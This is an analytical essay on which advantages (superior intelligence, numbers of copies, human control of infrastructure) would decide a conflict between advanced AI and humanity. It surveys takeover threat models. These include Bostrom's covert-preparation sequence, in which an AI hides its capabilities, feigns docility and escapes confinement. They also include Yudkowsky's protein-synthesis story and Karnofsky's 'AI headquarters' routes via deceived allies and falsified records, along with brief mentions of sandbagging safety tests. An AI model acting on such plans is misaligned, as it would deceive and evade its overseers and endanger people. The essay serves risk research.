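# Which advantages would decide a conflict between advanced AI and humanity

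## What counts as a conflict, and which advantages are in dispute

Computer scientists have asked since Alan Turing's day whether machines could escape human control. This has led to a narrower question about who would win a conflict between advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and humanity, and why. Four answers recur. The first is that superior intelligence would decide the outcome. The second is that AI would not need to be cleverer than people, because large numbers of fast copies would be enough. Sceptics reply that humans run the institutions, power stations and armies, and that this control would decide the outcome. Finally, some writers think the result would depend on what each side could withhold from the other or destroy.

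The question is who would prevail if AI systems opposed humans. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on which over 100 experts advised, names three factors behind a loss of human control: AI systems with the capabilities to undermine it, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives the systems access and opportunity. Asking who would prevail assumes the propensity and leaves the other two open, so an answer doesn't give the probability that a conflict will happen.

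### Terms

AI and humanity are in conflict when they pursue incompatible ends and at least one side uses force, sabotage, deception or denial of resources. Such a conflict can stay hidden for a long time. For example, an AI system that deliberately does badly on a safety test to avoid restrictions is already practising deception, even if nobody notices.

One possible outcome is a takeover, in which AI systems hold lasting control over what happens and humans cannot reverse it, even if nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people may remain numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of events and have no realistic way to regain it. Takeover is closest to this third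 outcome. Extinction requires much more explanation because people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an argument that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill everyone.

Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. This definition doesn't include physical work, so such a system could write software or design a bridge, but would need people or other machines to build the bridge. Superintelligence is AI far more able than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998).

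An AI can also be much more capable in some areas than in others. The researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that a dangerous system would need only the "crucial capabilities" for doing great damage, and he names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. How capable the system must be depends on the defences against it. For example, the same skill at making pathogens is a larger threat when biological defences are poor.

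Much of the later debate takes its vocabulary from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to bring complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

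Sotala's "major strategic advantage" is a lower bar, requiring only enough advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An attack that destroyed both civilisation and the attacking AI would meet this definition but not Bostrom's. Sotala also gives a reason why an AI system might strike with only a major advantage. If two systems could each reach a decisive advantage with enough preparation, the longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so a poor chance now may be better than a worse one later. In one of his scenarios, several escaped systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before humanity wins the conflict by containing them.

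### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, which correspond closely to three of the advantages in dispute: speed, coordination and capability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that interact, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, and can carry out intellectual tasks that they cannot manage in practice, much as people can do tasks that are beyond other animals.

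*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, uses an example to show that speed and numbers are different advantages. Someone who searches the internet for a fact at ten times the normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. Numbers help most when a group can split a task into parts and work on them at the same time, but its members then have to spend effort keeping each other informed. Large organisations are often slow for this reason, even when their employees are quick.

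One commenter on the guide took this point much further. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He concluded that adding scientists had achieved almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His count is weak evidence, and both explanations fit it about equally well. Still, a thousand minds may not do a thousand times the work of one, and any argument based on the number of AI copies has to account for that.

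Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could do the research that leads to a better mind, and so could a large, well-organised group. But this would take time, which an opponent in a conflict may not allow. How much time there is depends partly on how quickly AI passes from human ability to far beyond it.

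### What each side brings

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, which begins with hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2014 microprocessor ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light. These differences between components do not show that an AI system thinks ten million times faster than a person, because a brain has almost 100 billion neurons working in parallel. Bostrom judged that the brain's total processing power still compared well with that of computers at the time.

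An earlier catalogue gives more of the reasoning, and more of the doubts. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, groups the advantages under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps such as biased reasoning. On speed he notes that small differences add up: a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking in a year. But extra processors do not always buy speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

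1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it a little under ten times faster. The remaining tenth must run in sequence, and adding processors doesn't shorten it. The extra hardware can still let a system handle a larger problem in the same time or take more considerations into account at once.

Copying is the advantage with no human counterpart. A person takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Sotala estimated that one mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by taking over other people's computers. He assumed that it could hijack as many machines as the largest criminal networks of the day, up to 350,000, that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful, and that a mind needed 10¹³ operations a second. The estimate depends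 heavily on the last assumption, which nobody could check in 2012. If a mind needed a hundred times as much computing, the same machines could run only 120 copies.

Copies might also work together better than people do. Members of a large human group benefit from its success whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Minds with identical goals and no interest in their own survival would not have that temptation. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan", and imagines a billion copies that pool their learning every hour. But Sotala writes that digital minds that began as scans of human brains might co-operate no better than humans, and that being easy to copy could then even be a handicap. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems running on the same model may share the same weaknesses.

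Self-improvement is the last and most open-ended of the advantages usually credited to AI. A digital mind with access to its own code could rewrite it, test the changes on copies and keep the ones that worked. Better software can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning problem that Sotala cites, performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. It is uncertain whether a mind could be improved the same way. If general intelligence turns out to be a collection of specialized tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it could be slow and hard.

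The human side's advantages are mostly possessions. There are about eight billion people, with physical bodies, spread across the continents. They hold the weapons and own the power grids and chip factories that every AI system depends on. Their governments, companies and armies have long experience of organising large projects. Bostrom observes that humans also get to make the first move. Sienicki and Sienicki add that humans write the laws and authorise each deployment, and that where a model runs on known machines, its operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut the hardware down.

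People who possess the machines an AI system runs on may not always control it, however. To switch it off, they must notice the danger, find every machine involved and be able to manage without whatever the system was doing for them. An organisation can keep the legal right to shut a system down long after it has lost any workable alternative. The system also might not be confined to a laboratory when the conflict starts. Sotala lists several reasons why its makers might release it or put it in charge of a company, including profit, competition, conviction and misplaced confidence in its safety. It might even remain an adviser officially while nobody dared to overrule it.

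He uses the term "optimization power" for an agent's whole ability to achieve its goals, including allies and resources as well as mental faculties. An AI side would probably begin with great mental ability but few physical resources, and the four views differ on whether it could use that ability to gain resources before people took its computers away.

### Capabilities linked to loss of control

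Bengio and colleagues ask what capabilities an AI system would need for loss of control to occur. They use that term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, so it is somewhat broader than takeover. They list seven relevant capabilities and do not present the list as complete.

| Capability | What it means |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously: making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using tools in spite of obstacles |
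| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own aims and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, for example that it is undergoing a test |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to believe or do something |
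| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

According to Bengio and colleagues, experts do not agree on which combination of these capabilities would be needed, or at what level. Most of the seven capabilities in the table concern escaping human control and staying outside it. None covers mining, manufacturing or running a power station, so a system could have all seven and still depend on human labour. Bengio and colleagues treat the system's surroundings separately, under deployment: how critical the processes it touches are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do.

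Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis traces how a disaster could unfold and which barriers would have to give way. It names five dimensions for an AI system that acts on its own: capability (what it can do), autonomy (how far it can choose and carry out actions without approval), access (the channels through which it can affect anything outside itself), persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (skill at acting against others who respond). To these they add the weakness of the safeguards around the system. They also write "effective power" as a function of cognitive capabilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, within a given environment of institutions and controls. They don't specify the function's form or give its terms weights, so it can't be used to calculate a winner, but it shows how many factors matter besides intelligence.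 A mediocre system that millions of people rely on may have much more effective power than a brilliant one with no channel to the outside.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing systems have such capabilities. It grades 19 studies covering eight properties on whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold outside the laboratory. Six properties were rated "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure that defines success) and goal misgeneralisation (learning an aim that fits the training but not the intention). Autonomous replication was rated "speculative", because the two studies of it conflicted, and situational awareness "weakly implausible". These labels grade the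 evidence and are not probabilities. They are also a poor guide to what AI can do now, because they rest on systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind present ones. The rating for situational awareness is the least certain, since more lenient grading reverses it, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight grades into a single estimate, because no validated model specifies how the properties work together.

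## The view that superior intelligence would decide it

People who hold this view accept that AI systems would enter a conflict with few possessions, but think this would hardly matter because a mind far better than ours at planning, science and persuasion could acquire whatever it lacked. Its main defenders include Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Together they wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Holden Karnofsky calls this the "standard" argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes.

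MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) pictures a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, fitting about two centuries of thinking into each week. MIRI expects it to win because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against one from the 11th century. MIRI concedes that new technology needs testing, and that faster thinking doesn't make a test run faster. But it expects able planners to manage with fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do by planning carefully and running cheap simulations. However, probe designers can skip tests partly because earlier engineers ran so many, and a wholly new technology has no such history.

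### Six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world, and calls sufficient excellence at any of them a "superpower". He doesn't measure a superintelligence by its IQ because, he writes, even if we knew an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

| Superpower | Skills | Use in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Making itself more intelligent |
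| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, influencing governments |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escaping, stealing money and computing power, hijacking infrastructure or military robots |
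| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Creating weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

These abilities count as superpowers only relative to the opposition. A system has the hacking superpower if it is much better than the people who defend the computers. Bostrom sets a higher standard for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, where the system must substantially exceed the rest of the world combined. Only one system at a time can therefore hold a given superpower. Much of the argument's force comes from this definition, since a system that could plan better than its rivals and invent more than everyone else combined would obviously be very hard to beat. Whether any system would get that far ahead is less clear, especially if the rest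 of the world had capable AI systems of its own.

Bostrom thinks one superpower can be enough to gain the others. The clearest case is intelligence amplification, since a system that is very good at improving AI can work on itself, including on any skills it lacks. An early version might resemble the stereotype of a clever programmer with no social sense, but it could develop social skills later. A system that is very good at strategizing could gain the other superpowers less directly, by making itself the one that human researchers most wanted to improve.

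Bostrom is less sure about systems with narrower abilities. A very large group of human-like minds might be extremely productive but plan badly. An engineering AI might design advanced machines and do little else, although he suspects that real engineering takes wider abilities, such as understanding what people want, handling unexpected faults and obtaining materials. He leaves open whether a system could be stuck for long with only some of the six abilities.

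The system would need time to gain the abilities it lacks, and its opponents might not allow it that time. In Bostrom's account of a takeover, the system deals with this problem by preparing in secret.

### From hidden preparation to open action

The account has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve its own intelligence but still depends on human programmers for most of the work. The second phase, which Bostrom calls recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement then helps it make the next one, and it develops all six superpowers.

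Next, the system prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If its makers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it or finds a security flaw. It can then earn or steal money, buy computing power, and look for ways to act in the physical world, such as hijacked robots, hired services or human helpers. Bostrom thinks a single accomplice would probably be enough, because a superintelligence's "power resides in its brain, not its hands".

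The final phase, overt implementation, begins when the system no longer needs secrecy. It might attack people with a weapon it had developed and deployed in secret, or take over existing weapons and political processes. If it were certain that nobody could interfere, it might not target people at all, but start building on a scale that destroyed their habitat.

Humans are strongest in the first phase, when the system still needs them, and by the last phase they have already lost. The account therefore depends on the middle two phases, when the system has to become far more capable than its makers before they notice and respond. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could attempt many takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. But each extra plan gives people another chance to discover what is happening, and one discovery could expose the other plans.

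Bostrom argues that a greater technological lead would reduce the harm done in taking control by force. His example is the United States, which alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It might have been able to impose a world government by force, but nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm. A country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, would be much more tempted to do it. An AI system with only a lead like the Americans' might have to destroy much of what it wanted to control, including the power stations and factories that kept it running.

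### Which advantages matter in the takeover stories

Yudkowsky has long illustrated the danger with one story. Bostrom retells it in his book, and Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives a shorter version. An AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It orders the ingredients online from commercial laboratories and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix them. The result is a crude molecular machine that builds better machines, which eventually kill everyone at the same moment.

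The plan requires superhuman ability only to design the proteins and to get from crude molecular machines to advanced ones, both of which are technology research. Bostrom observes that the other steps need no more than human intelligence. People deceive strangers on the internet every day, and a human came up with the plan.

Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, and that he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. This is a fair reply to that one objection, but the story depends mostly on designing a molecular factory that works after little or no testing, which is a different task from predicting a protein's shape.

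The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book also tells a takeover story. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they offer it as an example and accept that nobody can know how a disaster would really happen. They make the general case in a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to their *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how an AI could threaten people while stuck inside a computer and whether the AI would need long to develop a decisive technological advantage. In Yudkowsky's older story, the AI likewise needs a way to act on the world and a technological lead that arrives before people can respond.

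Pointing out a weak step in either story doesn't refute the view. Its defenders say they can predict who would win without knowing how.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky explains the reasoning in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. He would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, since he could only pick the best move he could find himself. Yet he expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive.

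The 2025 book applies this to AI. In his review, Steven Adler describes its distinction between "hard calls" about the path events will take and "easy calls" about where they will end. Someone who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, but it is an easy call that he will lose. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who extends the comparison by calling the world "a larger chess board".

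The argument carries over only if several things that are true of chess are also true of the world. Yudkowsky says that to predict his friend will reach the airport, he must know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city. Anyone who assumes a conflict has already assumed the AI's aim, but its skill and knowledge need separate support. Stockfish knows all the rules and sees the entire board, but an AI system planning a takeover would have to find out which computers people were monitoring, whom it could trust and whether an untried weapon worked.

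People are also confident about Stockfish because they have seen it win many games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so the prediction that it would win has to be based on a theory of what intelligence can do.

The contest must also leave room for surprising strategies, a condition that AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, states explicitly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that in noughts and crosses even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A related entry, *Rich domain*, defines the kind of contest in which surprises are possible. It has too many irregular possibilities for people to search for all the best strategies, and they can't easily use its known rules to prove that a given outcome is impossible.

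The real world fits this definition well. Even noughts and crosses fits it when played in the real world, because a player with an internet connection could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. People might not recognise some strategies even when looking straight at them. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century, who would not know the physics that makes it work. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology may be surprising in similar ways, because we understand our own minds so poorly.

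MIRI concludes that a superintelligence would be harder to outmanoeuvre in life than in chess because it would have more options. The argument is sound but incomplete, since a complicated world also contains accidents and missing information that can ruin a good plan. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter replied that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Such plans would help only if they exist and are good enough to win.

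Chess also gives both players equal forces, whereas humans would start a conflict with nearly all the physical resources, so the comparison with Stockfish doesn't show how large a handicap better play can overcome. Historical conquests and chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces are better evidence of that.

### Chimpanzees, culture and the source of human power

The other main argument compares humans with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but AISafety.info argues that humans would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the two sides were equal in number. Bostrom attributes human dominance mainly to a slightly wider set of mental faculties than other animals have. If a small difference had such large effects, a much larger one could leave people helpless. He suggests that a superintelligence might be smarter than a person in the way a person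 is smarter than a beetle or a worm.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that power doesn't rise steadily with intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes his review. He notes that brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without the power that humans have over mice. His point suggests that the last step crossed some threshold, and it is unclear whether there is another above human ability.

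The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this threshold was culture, which in his view explains humans' success. Each generation inherits a body of knowledge, adds to it and passes it on, until it contains more than anyone could work out in a lifetime. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 through the rainforest of Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. The men were experienced and well supplied, but after their fishhook broke they could not make the hooks, spears and canoes that the Cuna used routinely, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves with food they found. Six died before a British team with Cuna guides rescued the others. The Cuna had prospered in the same forest for centuries, as had monkeys with much smaller brains.

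Useful techniques can spread even when nobody understands them. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra, but cooks told researchers that the ash was merely their custom. Henrich argues that larger and better connected populations build up such knowledge faster. If he is right, humans beat chimpanzees because chimpanzees can barely accumulate knowledge across generations. Humans already can, so AI systems might have an advantage in how fast they accumulate knowledge, but this would only be a difference of degree.

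Defenders of the intelligence view can reply that AI systems would not be in Strain's position. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, so they begin with much of what people have learned. They can also share new knowledge by copying it, as Bostrom's "copy clan" would. He says that greater intelligence gave humans their power by letting them transmit culture more efficiently. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why this power should be attributed to general intelligence when better communication and storage might explain it equally well, but grants that AI may well have those too.

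This reply largely preserves the forecast but changes the reason for it. AI might win because many systems pooled what they knew, which is closer to the argument from numbers than to the idea of one brilliant mind. The culture objection also still partly applies where knowledge isn't written down. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and studying the engines helped people develop the theory. AI systems that needed new knowledge of this sort would have to build things and test them, however well they knew the existing books.

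### What would count against this view

The view is hard to test directly. If nobody could describe a convincing takeover plan, its defenders would not count that against it, because they expect a winning plan to be one that people could not think of. A failed takeover attempt might not settle the matter either, because Yudkowsky's claim is about a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", and he could say that the failed system was not intelligent enough. An extreme advantage in intelligence probably would be decisive, and few critics need to deny that. The dispute is over how large the advantage would have to be, and whether a system could reach that level before people stopped it.

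Evidence on those points could weaken the view considerably. If new technologies proved to need long series of physical tests even when AI did all the thinking, MIRI's comparison with the 11th-century army would be much less convincing, because the AI side would take years to gain its lead and would have to hide the laboratories as well as the plan. The view would also be weaker if AI systems became far better than people at science but stayed mediocre at strategy and deception for a long time. People could then use them to strengthen their defences before any system had the whole set of superpowers.

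Reliable detection would undermine Bostrom's takeover sequence more directly, since a system caught preparing in secret would have to fight before it was ready. But evidence that detection is reliable would have to come from systems capable of hiding their plans. MIRI points out that a system with no opportunity to seize power may behave quite differently from one that has the opportunity, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a system would act if it could seize power.

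The view also fits poorly with a world of several equally advanced AI systems, because none could out-invent all the others combined. Yudkowsky doubts that this would save humanity. He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to co-operate with one another and leave humanity out, partly because they could reason about each other's code, which people could not do. If so, a balance among AI systems would protect people only while some of those systems had a reason to side with humanity.

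## The view that human-level AI could win by numbers

Some writers think AI could win without superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for this in a 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He argues that even with roughly human abilities, AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and gaining more resources. He compares them to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about such people even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

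This version does not require guessing what a superintelligence could do. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky says he can make the whole case for concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He still assumes a lot, because he means copies of the most capable humans, with the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Such a population would have no children or pensioners, so it would be stronger than a human population of the same size. Karnofsky has a personal connection to the industry. He is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes him as working there.

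### The arithmetic of copying

The argument starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a lot to develop but costs a user very little to run. A company that has just trained the first human-level AI therefore owns enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

He took his figures from "biological anchors", a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain. In his example, human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for

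10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. Equivalently, it could run 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky, who rounds this to several hundred million, says it would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. It would also be 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about five billion.

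The calculation gives an amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies. If it took four months, the computers must be three times as powerful and could run about 950 million.

The result is also only as reliable as its estimates of training compute and of the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky set the compute per copy at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure with the same training compute would cut the population to 32 million. He points out that her central estimates for both inputs would give a larger population than his, but at a later date.

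These inputs are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, the computers OpenAI used to run its models performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take about 270 years. Newer estimates start from the chips companies have or will soon have.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, gives a central estimate of seven million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It compares how many tokens, or fragments of words, people and models get through in a day. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000, which would make the models equal to 80 million people.

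But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that took a human an hour. By that measure, the models could do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get seven million, a figure that covers only tasks AI could already do.

Karnofsky's method would have given a lower number, a little over one million workers, because it divides the same computing capacity by 10¹⁴ operations a second. In his example, he therefore assumed far more computing than OpenAI had in 2025, but he may have underestimated how many workers a given amount could support.

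A year later, Li and Bye (2026) arrived at much larger numbers in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, which estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They worked out how many chips the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, would allow, and how many agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the leading models at the same time. Since agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of eight billion employees.

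These figures reach Karnofsky's range almost a decade before 2036. But he counted the copies a single company could run, while Li and Bye count all the chips that the world's memory supply allows to be made. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips idle, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.

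The capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly, partly because each chip does more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the hardware running agents more efficiently. Karnofsky's argument relies on this kind of growth continuing, with the copies doing much of the research themselves.

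### From a workforce to a headquarters

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies earn money, which pays for computers to run more copies. People might rent the computers because the copies are profitable, or the copies might rent them through human allies or by posing as customers. Other copies work out how to run more of themselves on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks the population could soon reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

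The hostile copies mostly behave well during this period, because good behaviour lets their numbers grow. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the verge of revolution, which avoids isolated, hopeless attacks but can start fighting very quickly once it sees a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, such as systems caught lying or stealing, but doubts that these would make the whole world stop using AI.

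Numbers would not help much if people could switch off or attack the few places that hold most of the servers. To survive this, the copies need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build weapons. He suggests several ways to get one:

- Human allies, whom the copies have paid, deceived, threatened or won over with promises, buy the property and rent the servers in their own names.
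- Copies inside a company exploit security flaws to produce false records. The company thinks they are doing its work while they use its servers for their own.
- Copies that already operate military drones use them to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government that will protect it.

The copies then expand their headquarters until they have enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries. The headquarters might also be underground or divided among many sites. From there the copies could build a larger arsenal than humanity's, take control of other people's computers and weapons, or release a biological weapon.

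Keeping the number of AI systems small might not prevent this. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers and few AI systems on them as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single escaped system could make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and start renting servers, and to outsiders the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

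However, there probably wouldn't be much spare hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* found that the world's capacity to run AI models was more than tripling each year, while demand at current prices was growing about tenfold. If that continued, an escaped system would have to outbid paying customers or steal capacity already in use, and either would make it easier to notice.

### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

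Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of the argument that combines numbers with superior ability. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or together, perhaps with some groups trained as specialists. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but could also be much further off.

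Amodei treats the arrival of advanced AI as a national security problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his thought experiment, in which 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He asks readers to imagine they are the national security adviser of a major state, deciding how to respond to a country that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thinks this might be the most serious national security threat in a century. He writes that the country, if it chose to, "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world".

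Fifty million people thinking at ten times the normal speed would do as much thinking as 500 million at normal speed, which is more than Karnofsky's 317 million. But Amodei chose the 50 million for a thought experiment rather than estimating it from a count of chips. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project AI 2027, tried to derive such a figure. It projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computers.

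Both versions make a takeover easier to imagine than Karnofsky's does, but they are weaker evidence that numbers alone would be enough. Even if 50 million geniuses could take over the world, 50 million competent office workers might not be able to. The comparison with a country also overstates the AIs' position, since a real country has land and an army. Amodei considers the AIs' lack of bodies the best counterargument, and replies that the geniuses could take over connected infrastructure or build robots.

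### Would the copies be one side?

In this essay, Karnofsky assumes without argument that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and he asks what would happen next. The assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the question of who would win, but the result depends heavily on it, because only the copies that join the attack add to its strength. If half of the 317 million copies stayed loyal, humanity would have some 158 million tireless workers of its own, as well as nearly all other resources.

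Like Yudkowsky, Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would protect people if the systems were willing to unite, since what matters then is the total number on each side. Copying AI systems can also give people the advantage in numbers. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky describes a hopeful outcome in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals.

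There is some reason to expect copies of a single model to share an aim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind AI 2027, told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, there would be "basically 10 minds" making almost all the decisions. A flaw in one model's values could then affect a million copies at once. Common origins make co-operation easier but don't guarantee it, because the copies would have different instructions, employers and recent experiences. Amodei also allows that his geniuses' motivations might range from obedient to alien.

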